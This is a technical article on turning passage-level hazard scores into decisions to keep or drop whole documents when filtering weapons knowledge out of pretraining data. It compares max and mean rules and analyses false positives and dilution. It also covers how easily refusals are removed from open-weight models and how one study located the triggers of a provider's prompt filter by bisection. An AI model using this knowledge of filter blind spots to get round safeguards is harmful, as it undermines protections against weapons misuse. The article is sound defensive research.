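# Aggregating passage-level hazard scores into document keep-or-drop decisions

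## From scored passages to one decision about a document

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of web pages, papers and books. A small part of that text could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Pretraining data filtering finds and removes such text before training starts. Most filters keep or drop whole documents. A classifier, usually a small language model trained for the purpose, scores the text for danger, and the developer drops documents that score too high. The classifier scores long documents in pieces, so a 300-page book gets hundreds of scores, and the developer needs a rule for combining them into one decision to keep or drop the book.

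Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge from users by training a model to refuse, screening its inputs and outputs, or monitoring the accounts that use it. In September 2026, McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that the company had blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported biological weapons work. This kind of monitoring requires a company to control access to the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model privately and retrain it, and the refusals tend to be easy to remove. "Unlearning" methods, which try to erase knowledge after training, have a similar weakness, and Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, give this as their reason for removing the text from the pretraining data.

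The evidence that filtering works is fairly good but not uniform. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without the text their classifier had marked as harmful. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science, where guessing earns 25%, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is a third of the model's lead over guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered biology text from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Even after retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material, as an attacker might do, these models had less knowledge of the subject than an unfiltered one. Other experiments found much weaker protection. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and found that retraining on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers was enough for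 a 1-billion-parameter model to predict such papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) restored the filtered ability in models of proteins for about $80 of computing. Predicting medical prose and answering questions on dangerous biology are different tests, so the results do not flatly contradict each other. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (AI Security Institute, 2026) still counts stringent filtering among the most promising safeguards for models with public weights.

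OpenAI said it had filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). But O'Brien and colleagues found no developer that gave precise details of what it removed or how.

In outline, the procedure runs as follows. The developer cuts a document into *n* passages, also called chunks. The classifier gives each passage a *hazard score*, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the passage is to contain dangerous knowledge. An *aggregation rule* *A* combines the scores into a single number. The developer then compares that number with a *threshold* *t* and drops the document if

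*A*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) > *t*.

*A* can be the highest score, the average of all the scores or the average of the top few. It can also be the number of *flagged* passages, meaning those that score above a threshold, or a function that the developer trains on labelled documents. The same scores can lead the developer to keep a document under one rule and drop it under another.

### Why filters cut documents up

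A classifier that scores hundreds of millions of documents must be cheap to run. Chen and colleagues got their best classification results on test documents by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but running such a large model over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller one. Small classifiers usually accept only short inputs. O'Brien and colleagues scored chunks because many of their documents exceeded their classifier's limit of 8,192 tokens.

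Reading only part of each document takes even less compute. The quality classifier in *Gaperon* (2025), a project to train English and French models, stops at 512 tokens. That may be enough to judge quality, since a badly written page tends to be badly written throughout. But it is a poor way to find hazards, because a dangerous passage can appear anywhere, and 512 tokens are less than 1% of a 60,000-token book.

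A classifier that can read a whole book at once can still miss a dangerous passage, because the harmless text around it can weaken its signal. This effect is called *dilution*. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed toxic, offensive or hateful sentences with ordinary ones in prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens, then asked three open models to list the harmful ones. The models found a smaller share of them as the prompts grew, and did worse when harmful sentences made up 5% of a prompt than when they made up 25%. Given one sentence at a time, Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic sentences in one dataset, but 72% of its flags were wrong. Insults in artificial prompts are very different from weapons knowledge in pretraining documents, but splitting a document into passages should likewise reduce dilution while creating many more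 chances for a false alarm.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured how often medical material appears in small amounts inside other text, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their corpus of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The remaining documents, roughly 40%, contained a little medicine but were mostly about something else. Weapons knowledge is far rarer than medicine, so these proportions will not apply to it, but nothing suggests that it appears only in documents about weapons.

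### How unevenly documents differ in length

In a web corpus, a "document" is whatever a crawler found at one address or in one file, from a two-line notice to a doctoral thesis. The web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used for pretraining held about 500 billion tokens in 410 million documents, or roughly 1,200 tokens each. Averages like this can hide wide variation in length. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026), a collection of public web pages and PDFs from German universities, reports a median of 337 tokens for a web page and 1,292 for a PDF, but a quarter of all its tokens came from documents of at least 131,072 tokens. In the UK legislation of *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), a collection of copyright-clean training text, the median document has 2,493 tokens and the mean is 32,675.

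With passages of 500 tokens, a typical university web page is a single passage, so its highest and average scores are the same. The choice of aggregation rule matters only for longer documents, which are a minority of the files but hold much of the text. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured this imbalance in 7.9 million PDFs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Files of more than 50 pages made up 5% of the documents and 53.5% of the text. A filter that lost only those files would keep 95% of the documents but only 46.5% of the text. Foppiano recommends giving corpus statistics in tokens as well as documents, and this advice applies well to hazard filters.

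### Two errors and what they cost

A filter can miss a dangerous document and leave it in training, or it can drop a harmless one.

A model may not need to see a fact thousands of times to learn it, so even a few misses by a filter could matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, acquired basic French from English documents with an occasional French phrase in them. They also corrupted their own filter's labels at random and found that when errors were few, even a small increase made filtering markedly less effective. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish while trying to filter out the Spanish. The model's command of Spanish recovered quickly once even a few Spanish stories slipped through. All this evidence comes from broad stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. A language or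 a branch of science is spread over a whole corpus, whereas a laboratory protocol may fit on one page, and the effect of missing that page is still unknown.

When a filter wrongly drops a document, the developer loses all of its text. Even a correct drop removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that only half the tokens were medical in the documents their document-level classifier had labelled medical. The losses also vary by subject. Chen and colleagues observed that an over-aggressive filter mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology, the fields whose vocabulary is closest to the target's. A long virology textbook is about the worst case, because it is full of words that can raise a classifier's hazard score, contains as much text as dozens of average web pages, and is useful for training a model meant to help with medicine or vaccine research.

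How much over-filtering should worry a developer is disputed. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately leaned towards it. Their strictest filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a list of suspicious words, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. On a mixed test set, the word list flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The resulting model's average score on four general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 56.05% to 55.53%. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same work, concludes that too little filtering is the more common worry. That conclusion is reasonable, with two reservations. Three of the four benchmarks test common sense or reading comprehension, so their scores would barely change if a model lost knowledge of advanced virology. The filtered models also trained on as many tokens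 as the unfiltered one, so the results apply to developers who have enough other text to replace what they remove.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a sample of raw web text with five filtered versions and found that large enough models, trained for long enough, did best on the raw sample. Their filters selected for language and quality, so the result has no bearing on whether to remove weapons knowledge. But it suggests that throwing out harmless text by mistake will become a more serious loss if computing power grows faster than the supply of text.

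Three rates measure these errors. The *passage false-positive rate* is the share of harmless passages that the classifier flags. *Passage recall* is the share of dangerous passages that it flags. The *document false-positive rate* is the share of harmless documents that the aggregation rule drops. The two passage rates describe the classifier, and a developer can measure them on labelled passages. The document rate also depends on the rule and the number of passages in each document, so a classifier that does very well on single passages may still do badly on books.

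### A textbook and a forum post

This invented example compares the rules on the same three documents. Each passage has 500 tokens, and the classifier flags 0.5% of harmless passages and 90% of dangerous ones.

| Document | Passages | Tokens | Dangerous passages | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology textbook | 120 | 60,000 | 0 | Keep |
| The same textbook with one dangerous passage | 120 | 60,000 | 1 | Drop |
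| Forum post | 2 | 1,000 | 1 | Drop |

The forum post is close to the average length of a document in the corpus of O'Brien and colleagues. The textbook is unusually long, though far from the longest a crawler collects. The dangerous passage makes up half of the forum post but less than 1% of the altered textbook, where it replaces one harmless passage and leaves 119 others. "Drop" is the right decision for the altered textbook only because the choice here is to keep or drop the whole document.

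Some rules use raw scores instead of flags. For these, a harmless passage scores 0.02 on average and a dangerous one scores 0.95. These figures leave out the one dangerous passage in ten that the classifier fails to recognise.

At a rate of 0.5%, the harmless textbook collects 0.6 false flags on average. To calculate how those flags are spread over many such textbooks, we also assume that the classifier's errors are independent, meaning that an error on one passage doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. Real textbooks break this assumption. A classifier that wrongly flags one page on how a virus enters a cell will probably flag the following page too, since the two pages share a subject and most of their vocabulary. We assume independence to keep the first calculations simple, and relax it in later ones.

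## Dropping a document when any passage is flagged

The *max rule* uses only the worst passage. The developer drops a document if its highest passage score exceeds the threshold:

max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) > *t*.

The highest score exceeds *t* exactly when at least one score does, so the rule is equivalent to a logical OR over the passage flags. The filter drops the document if any passage has a flag and keeps it only if every passage scores at or below *t*.

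Under this rule, the decision depends only on whether any passage is flagged. One flagged passage out of 120 leads to the same decision as 120 out of 120, wherever it appears in the document. Adding harmless passages can't lower the highest score, so a page of laboratory instructions leads to a drop as surely inside a 300-page book as on its own. Harmless text can still dilute the score within a passage, since a dangerous paragraph may share a 500-token passage with harmless ones. The rule also saves computation, because the developer can stop scoring a document at its first flag.

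This rule has the drawback of flagging long documents more often than short ones, even if their passages are no more dangerous, because every extra passage is another chance for a false alarm. A classifier's scores vary with wording and subject even among harmless passages, so the highest of 120 such scores will usually be higher than the highest of two.

### How false alarms add up

Let *a* be the passage false-positive rate. A harmless passage escapes a flag with probability 1 − *a*. If the classifier's errors are independent, the probability that all *n* passages of a harmless document escape is the product of *n* such terms, (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The filter drops the document in every other case, so the document false-positive rate is

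1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

For the harmless virology textbook, *a* is 0.005 and *n* is 120. Since 0.995¹²⁰ is about 0.548, the filter drops the book about 45% of the time. With the same classifier and threshold, it drops a harmless two-passage forum post with probability 1 − 0.995², or about 1% of the time. The table gives the rate for other lengths, again with 500-token passages.

| Passages in a harmless document | Tokens | Chance that the filter drops it |
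|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 25,000 | 22.2% |
| 120 | 60,000 | 45.2% |
| 600 | 300,000 | 95.1% |

For short documents the rate is close to *n* times *a*. For longer documents it rises more slowly, because a second false flag has no further effect on a document that the filter is already dropping. The rate passes one half at 139 passages, or about 70,000 tokens.

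The loss is even greater when measured in tokens. In a collection of 950 harmless forum posts and 50 harmless textbooks, with the lengths used above, the filter drops on average about nine posts and 23 textbooks. Although the classifier wrongly flags only 0.5% of passages, the filter removes 3.2% of the documents and 35% of the text.

A developer who wanted to lose no more than 1% of harmless textbooks would need a passage false-positive rate of about one in 12,000, instead of one in 200. Raising the threshold lowers this rate, but it also lowers recall because more dangerous passages fall below the threshold. So low a rate is also hard to verify, since the developer would have to test the classifier on about 120,000 passages known to be harmless to expect ten false flags.

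### Why measured recall comes out too high

Now take the altered textbook, with one dangerous passage and 119 harmless ones. Let *r* be passage recall. The filter keeps the book only if the classifier misses the dangerous passage and also raises no false alarm on any of the others. The probability of a drop is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With a recall of 90%, this comes to 1 − 0.1 × 0.995¹¹⁹, or about 94.5%. That is 4.5 percentage points above the recall because the filter also drops books in which the classifier misses the dangerous passage but flags a harmless one.

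A lucky drop keeps the dangerous passage out of the training corpus just as a correct detection would. But the 94.5% figure overstates how well the filter detects danger. A classifier that flagged 0.5% of all passages at random would drop 45% of the altered textbooks, and 95% of similar books with 600 passages. The figure also doesn't apply to shorter documents. The forum post with one dangerous passage out of two has only a little over a 90% chance of being dropped. Improving the classifier so that it raised fewer false alarms would lower measured recall on long documents.

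It is more informative to compare dangerous documents with harmless ones of the same length. Subtracting one drop rate from the other gives

(*r* − *a*)(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹.

This difference is 89 percentage points for forum posts and 49 for textbooks. For books of 600 passages, it is about four points, because the filter drops nearly all of them, whether dangerous or harmless.

The problem is worse because dangerous text is rare. If one document in a thousand contains a dangerous passage, about one in 12 of the forum posts that the filter drops would be dangerous, compared with about one in 480 of the textbooks it drops.

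### When errors are not independent

If false alarms can fall in any pattern, a passage false-positive rate of *a* implies only that the document rate is between *a* and *n* times *a*. For the textbook, that range is 0.5% to 60%. The document rate is at the lower limit if the classifier flags either every passage in a harmless book or none, and at the upper limit if no harmless book receives more than one false flag.

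Real errors probably cluster to some degree. Suppose the textbook consists of 30 runs of four passages, and the classifier wrongly flags either all four passages in a run or none. If it flags 0.5% of the runs, the passage false-positive rate is unchanged, but the book has 30 independent chances of a false alarm instead of 120. The filter drops it about 14% of the time instead of 45%, because most of the false flags fall in books that already have one.

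A technical subject such as virology has the opposite effect, because it raises the passage false-positive rate throughout the book. The 0.5% rate is an average over all harmless passages. Suppose one book in ten is on a subject close to the target, and the classifier wrongly flags 4.1% of passages in these books and 0.1% in the rest. If all the books are equally long, the average is still 0.5%. If errors are otherwise independent, the max rule would drop 99% of the harmless technical textbooks and 11% of the others. The loss over all the books is about 20%, less than half of what the simple formula predicts, but it includes nearly every book on virology. Even if the false flags in technical books came in runs of four, the filter would drop about 72% of those books.

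A developer therefore cannot calculate the document false-positive rate from the passage rate alone. It is safer to run the whole filter on complete harmless documents and report the results by subject and length.

Clustering affects missed passages too. If the classifier misses one dangerous passage in a book because its training data didn't cover the substance or technique, it will probably miss the book's other dangerous passages for the same reason. This makes the max rule less reliable for documents with several dangerous passages than it would be if misses were independent. With an independent 10% chance of missing each passage, the classifier would miss all three dangerous passages in a book only once in a thousand times.

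### The rule in a filter for dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues first select documents using a list of suspicious terms, then score them with a classifier. The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, an open language model for tasks such as classification. They trained it further on 198,184 documents, among them research papers on biology relevant to weapons, papers on ordinary biology and web pages that a larger model had labelled. They split documents longer than the model's 8,192-token limit into chunks and flag a document if any chunk scores above the threshold, which is the max rule.

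O'Brien and colleagues set their threshold at 0.0105. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the filter would drop a document as soon as one chunk had about a 1% chance of being hazardous. They chose this threshold because it removed about 5% of their annealing data, the 50 billion tokens of web, scientific and instructional text used in a final phase of training. They did not derive it from a tolerable level of risk or a target for false positives. They also kept tuning to a minimum to avoid overfitting the filter to their tests. Setting a threshold by the share of data removed limits how much the developer loses, but the removed 5% could be mostly dangerous or mostly harmless documents.

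They also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5, which removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. Nearly a third of the annealing documents that the word list had selected had a highest score between 0.0105 and 0.5, so the choice of threshold determined whether they were dropped.

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* web page, which describes the released models, lists test results for both thresholds. For the models compared here, the classifier screened both the pretraining and the annealing data.

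| Threshold | Annealing documents removed | Accuracy on weapons-related biology | Average on four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | None | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| 0.5 | 2.02% | 33.70% | 55.83% |
| 0.0105 | 4.96% | 30.50% | 57.37% |

Guessing would score 25% on the biology questions. Filtering at the higher threshold removed about 41% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, and filtering at the lower one removed about 62%. The documents that scored between the two thresholds therefore contained relevant knowledge, which the seemingly natural cut-off of 0.5 would have left in. The general average rose at the lower threshold, mostly because of a single reading comprehension test. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, EleutherAI reports a slight fall, from 44.92% without a filter to 44.13% at the higher threshold and 43.91% at the lower.

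These results show that a filter with a max rule can work, but they provide little evidence about how the rule affects long documents. The annealing data held 89 million documents with an average length of about 560 tokens, so at most 7% of them can have been longer than 8,192 tokens, and the true share was probably much smaller. In the pretraining data, where the average was about 1,200 tokens, the limit is 15%. Every other document fit into a single chunk, so its highest score was its only score. The 60,000-token textbook would have been split into eight chunks instead of 120 passages, which gives far fewer chances for a false alarm, although the classifier may not flag long chunks at the same rate as short ones.

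O'Brien and colleagues categorized the removed documents by source, but not by length. They did not measure the classifier's error rates on the pretraining or annealing data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, but they think their filters probably have high false-positive rates. Their random sample of removed documents includes a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

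All three are short enough for one chunk, so these errors can't be explained by a long document having more chances to be flagged. The first two were obviously flagged because of their subject. When O'Brien and colleagues had a larger model label web pages to train the classifier, they told it to mark borderline texts as hazardous and to lean toward doing the same with technical texts about COVID-19. If the classifier is this sensitive to a subject, a long book on that subject will give it many chances to raise a false alarm. It is unknown how many such books the filter dropped.

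### Counting a document as toxic because of one sentence

*What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ten large collections of text and code used as training data, offers some evidence on document length. However, it concerns offensive language and was meant to describe the data, not to filter it. The researchers ran a small toxicity classifier on each sentence separately and counted a document as toxic if any sentence was flagged, which is the max rule with sentences as passages. The table lists their results beside each collection's median document length.

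| Collection | Main content | Median tokens | Documents counted as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 10 | 1.09% |
| C4 | Web pages | 227 | 5.75% |
| The Pile | Mixed sources | 361 | 8.27% |
| mC4-en | Web pages | 397 | 6.09% |
| OSCAR | Web pages | 423 | 9.58% |
| The Stack | Computer code | 430 | 1.16% |
| RedPajama | Mixed sources | 514 | 10.3% |
| OpenWebText | Web pages | 634 | 16.47% |
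| S2ORC | Scientific papers | 4,538 | 10.52% |
| peS2o | Scientific papers | 4,582 | 9.56% |

Among the six collections of web pages and mixed sources, the toxic share almost always rises with the median length. The collections also differ in other ways. C4, for instance, already excluded pages containing words from a list of offensive terms. The percentages are not false-positive rates, because the flags include both correct detections and false alarms.

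By this count, a scientific paper in peS2o is more likely to be toxic than a web page in C4, but it is also about twenty times as long. A rough correction for length treats every document as having the median length for its collection and applies the formula for independent flags. On that basis, C4 has about twelve times as many flagged sentences per thousand tokens as peS2o. A developer who filtered with this classifier and rule would still have discarded about one scientific paper in ten.

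A second count by Elazar and colleagues supports this reading without assuming independence. They searched the same collections for a list of possibly offensive terms and reported the share of documents with at least one match. peS2o had the highest share, 17.0%, which they thought was perhaps surprising for a collection that does not come from the web. The share for OpenWebText was 13.8%. But their totals work out to about 140 such terms per million tokens in peS2o and 480 in OpenWebText. The papers in peS2o contain fewer of these terms for their length, but they are much longer, so a rule that needs only one match flags a larger share of them.

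### Wikipedia prompts that grew too long to pass

Collections differ in subject and style as well as length, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length. A clearer test would keep the same material and only add to it, which Potash (2026) happened to do in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*. Six language models played a guessing game in which one copy of a model saw a set of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles and asked yes/no questions to identify a secretly chosen one. The sets doubled repeatedly, from four paragraphs to 1,024, and each contained all the smaller ones. The largest was about 126,000 tokens long.

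Two of the six providers, both hosted in China, refused some of the longer prompts. Z.ai rejected every prompt with 1,024 paragraphs. Moonshot rejected prompts with 512 and almost all of those with 1,024. Both accepted smaller sets. By repeatedly halving the text and resubmitting it, Potash traced the refusals to three paragraphs: one on a class of Taiwanese frigates, one on a Chinese intellectual purged in the 1950s and one on a Hong Kong activist whom the Chinese authorities had detained. All three triggered Moonshot's filter. The paragraph on the activist also triggered Z.ai's filter, which Potash did not test on the other two.

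These filters screen prompts, not pretraining data, for politically sensitive content, among other things. Potash could not see how they work, so a filter might score the prompt in pieces or read it all at once. But a single paragraph, less than a thousandth of the text, was enough to block the entire prompt, as it would be under a max rule. On Z.ai, the prompt passed after Potash deleted one sentence from the paragraph about the activist.

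Length matters because a prompt with more paragraphs is more likely to include one that triggers a refusal. With three triggering paragraphs among 1,024, a random selection of 64 has about an 18% chance of including at least one, and a random half has about an 88% chance. Individual paragraphs in the larger prompts were no more sensitive than those in the smaller ones. Whether the refusals were errors depends on what the companies wanted to block, so a false-positive rate cannot be calculated from the refusals either.

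Moonshot's filter was also inconsistent. It let one prompt through twice and then blocked it ten times in a row, and one of the eight games with 1,024 paragraphs ran to the end. Potash therefore treated a single refusal as conclusive but accepted a pass only after three in a row. Finding Moonshot's triggers one by one took many repeated requests, about a hundred for the first search alone, because the companies refused the whole prompt without indicating which part had caused the refusal. A developer who filters a corpus with the max rule can find the passage responsible for a drop more easily if the filter saves every passage's score, because that passage has the highest one.

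## Averaging scores over the whole document

The *mean rule* uses every passage score instead of only the highest. The developer adds up the scores, divides by the number of passages and drops the document if the result exceeds the threshold:

(*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* > *t*.

Under the max rule, one false alarm is enough to drop a 120-passage textbook. Averaging limits this problem because a single passage raises the book's score by less than 0.01, but unfortunately a dangerous passage has just as little effect.

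Suppose one passage scores *h* and each of the other *n* − 1 passages scores *b*. The average is then

*b* + (*h* − *b*)/*n*.

The second term is the amount the dangerous passage adds to the average, and it is inversely proportional to the document's length. With the scores used earlier, 0.95 for a dangerous passage and 0.02 for a harmless one, the forum post averages 0.485. The textbook with one dangerous passage averages about 0.028, compared with 0.020 for the harmless original.

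Solving for *n* shows that the filter drops the document only if *n* is less than (*h* − *b*)/(*t* − *b*). The filter keeps a document of that length or longer, despite the passage.

| Threshold | Longest document that one dangerous passage can get dropped | Dangerous passages needed to drop the 120-passage textbook |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 passage (500 tokens) | 62 |
| 0.1 | 11 passages (5,500 tokens) | 11 |
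| 0.05 | 30 passages (15,000 tokens) | 4 |
| 0.03 | 92 passages (46,000 tokens) | 2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps even the forum post, half of which is dangerous. As the last column shows, the mean rule roughly measures the share of a document that is dangerous. At a threshold of 0.1, the filter drops a document only if that share exceeds 8.6%, regardless of the document's length.

### What averaging does well

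For some purposes the share is the right measure. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a filter that selects educational web text by cutting each document into 512-token chunks and averaging the chunk scores. The filter keeps only documents that score above the median on all three of its quality measures. Dilution is useful here because one clumsy paragraph shouldn't disqualify a good textbook.

Averaging also protects long harmless documents from random errors. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless passages, giving them a score of 0.95, and gives the rest about 0.015. The average is still 0.02. At a threshold of 0.1, the filter would drop the harmless textbook only if at least 11 of its 120 passages were false alarms. If errors are independent, the chance is less than one in a billion, compared with 45% under the max rule. Even for the technical books in the earlier example, where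 the classifier wrongly flags 4.1% of passages, the filter would drop about 1% of them instead of 99%.

Averaging does not remove errors that affect a whole book. If a virology textbook's vocabulary raises every passage's score to 0.12, the average is also 0.12 and the filter drops the book, however long it is.

The same property lets the mean rule catch a document that is mildly hazardous throughout. If every passage in a manual scores 0.3, a max rule with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the manual, while a mean rule with a threshold of 0.1 drops it. This advantage comes entirely from the lower threshold. The highest score is never below the average, so at equal thresholds the max rule drops every document that the mean rule drops. But a developer who uses the max rule on books can rarely set the threshold as low as 0.1, because it would drop too many of them.

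If the mean rule's threshold were low enough to catch the altered textbook too, the filter would again lose 45% of harmless textbooks. With the scores just described, the altered textbook averages 0.023 if the classifier raises no false alarms, and so does a harmless textbook with exactly one false alarm, so any threshold that catches the first also drops the second.

The problem gets worse in longer documents because the dangerous passage's contribution to the average shrinks as 1/*n*, while the random variation in the average shrinks only as 1/√*n*. The contribution is about ten times the standard deviation of the average in the forum post, 1.3 times in the textbook, and about 0.6 times in a book of 600 passages. Adjusting the threshold for length therefore cannot recover the lost signal.

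### Weighted averages and averages of logits

A plain mean counts every passage equally, even though the last one is often much shorter than the rest. Suppose a 1,020-token page is split into passages of 500, 500 and 20 tokens. If the 20-token passage scores 0.95 and the others score near 0, the plain mean is 0.33, while a mean weighted by passage length is 0.04. If one of the 500-token passages scores 0.95 instead, the plain mean is still 0.33, but the weighted mean rises to 0.48. Weighting makes the result depend less on where the cuts fall, but harmless passages still dilute the score of a hazardous one.

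Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, used a length-weighted mean to find pretraining documents that mix English with French, German or Spanish. A small classifier scored each sentence for language, and the weighted average of those scores gave the proportion of each language in the document. They then calculated the entropy of these proportions, which measures how mixed the document is, and sent documents above 0.1 to a larger model for checking. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.1 corresponds to an English document that is about 2% French. This threshold is sensitive, but it would still miss a 500-token French passage in a 60,000-token English book, because the passage makes up only 0.8% of the text.

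Some classifiers average *logits* instead of scores. The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which is zero at 0.5, falls without limit as the score approaches 0, and rises without limit as it approaches 1. The developer then converts the average logit back to a score. This gives 0.38 instead of 0.485 for the forum post, and 0.021 instead of 0.028 for the altered textbook.

The larger difference is that extreme scores affect a logit average much more than a plain mean. If the forum post's harmless passage scored 0.0001 instead of 0.02, its plain mean would barely move, from 0.485 to 0.475, but its logit average would fall from 0.38 to 0.04. A very low score on harmless text can therefore hide a dangerous passage even in a short document. A hazard score very close to 1 has the opposite effect, but in a long book the other passages still outweigh it.

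A classifier that reads the whole document can also do this kind of averaging internally. fastText, a text classifier that Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, represents each word as a list of numbers, averages these lists over the text and applies a linear classifier to the result. Every step before the final conversion to probabilities is linear, so the outcome is the same as giving each word its own logits and averaging those. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) explains that each word counts as often as it occurs. A 100-word paragraph in a 40,000-word book therefore supplies 1/400 of the average, even though nobody has split the book into passages.

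### Density measures and the Anthropic experiment

A *density* measure divides the number of listed suspicious terms in a document by its length. This is the mean rule applied to single words, with each listed term scored 1 and every other word scored 0. Twelve listed terms make up 3% of a 400-word page but only 0.03% of a 40,000-word book. Dividing by length can reverse a ranking, as it did when Elazar and colleagues counted offensive terms in scientific papers and web pages.

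For their weapons filter, Chen and colleagues compiled a list of weapons-related names that call for extra caution, and tried scoring each document by how densely these names occurred in it. This took the least compute of their methods. They also tested fastText, several methods that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a classifier made by fine-tuning a much smaller language model.

To compare the classifiers, they created harmless documents by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions. They created harmful ones by having a version of the model trained only to be helpful answer weapons-related questions. The fine-tuned classifier reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.94 out of 1, and a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.96. They left the list of names out of this comparison because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

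In the training experiment described earlier, the filtered and unfiltered models in each pair were trained on the same number of examples, because the filtered set came from a larger initial pool. The fall in accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points) came from filtering with the fine-tuned classifier at a threshold of 0.939. Tests of general knowledge, science, prose and code showed no significant loss.

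Adding a filter that flagged documents by their density of listed names did not consistently improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned classifier was already catching much of the text that contained those names. That is plausible, and dilution may also be part of the reason. A density measure responds most strongly to documents full of suspicious names, which a good classifier should recognise anyway, and only weakly to a long book with one dangerous page, where a second detector might have helped. The result is therefore evidence against adding a density measure to a good classifier, but not against using lists of names in other ways.

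Chen and colleagues do not say how they scored documents that were too long for the classifier, and the method matters a great deal at a threshold of 0.939. With the scores of the invented textbook, a max rule would drop the book for one dangerous passage, while a mean rule would drop it only if at least 119 of its 120 passages were dangerous. Their other checks don't settle how well the filter handled long documents. The test documents were answers to single questions, so they were unlikely to contain a little harmful text among a lot of harmless text. The researchers also reviewed samples of flagged pretraining data and found that the samples matched the intended target, but reviewing flagged data cannot show what the filter missed.

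### Whether one paragraph matters to the model

A developer could defend the mean rule by arguing that a model learns very little from a single hazardous paragraph in a long book. If so, missing the paragraph does almost no harm, which the value of keeping the book outweighs.

A model learns by predicting tokens, so what it learns from a document is not proportional to the document's average hazard. Training also usually cuts long documents into pieces. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) describes how Google's PaLM trained on 2,048-token examples made by joining and truncating documents. A dangerous 500-token passage gives such a model about the same material to learn from whether it comes from a forum post or a textbook. The passage's rarity in the whole corpus could make it harmless, but the mean rule does not measure that.

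There is good evidence that models often fail to learn rare facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall details such as birthplaces. When the biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Above roughly 30%, recall rose quickly. Gu and colleagues explain that the biographies and web text compete for limited capacity, and a small model reduces its errors more by learning common patterns in the web text. But the share needed falls as models grow, so the result is less reassuring for large models. The small model also had 320,000 biographies to learn, far more than a handful of laboratory procedures.

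*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested rarer text in larger models. It inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using between zero and 256 copies of each item. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion, and text that appeared only in the first quarter of training was forgotten by the end. Both findings support the defence. However, in models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The larger models also needed fewer copies. Commercial models train on far more text, which should weaken the effect of one copy, but many are also much larger, which should strengthen it.

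A filter that judges pages by their main language can leave in enough text in another language for a model to learn rudimentary translation. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that non-English pages were removed from GPT-2's training data. A language detector still found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000, and the examples printed in the paper are short French phrases quoted inside English pages. GPT-2 scored 11.5 when translating French into English on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5, and GPT-2 scored only 5 when translating English into French.

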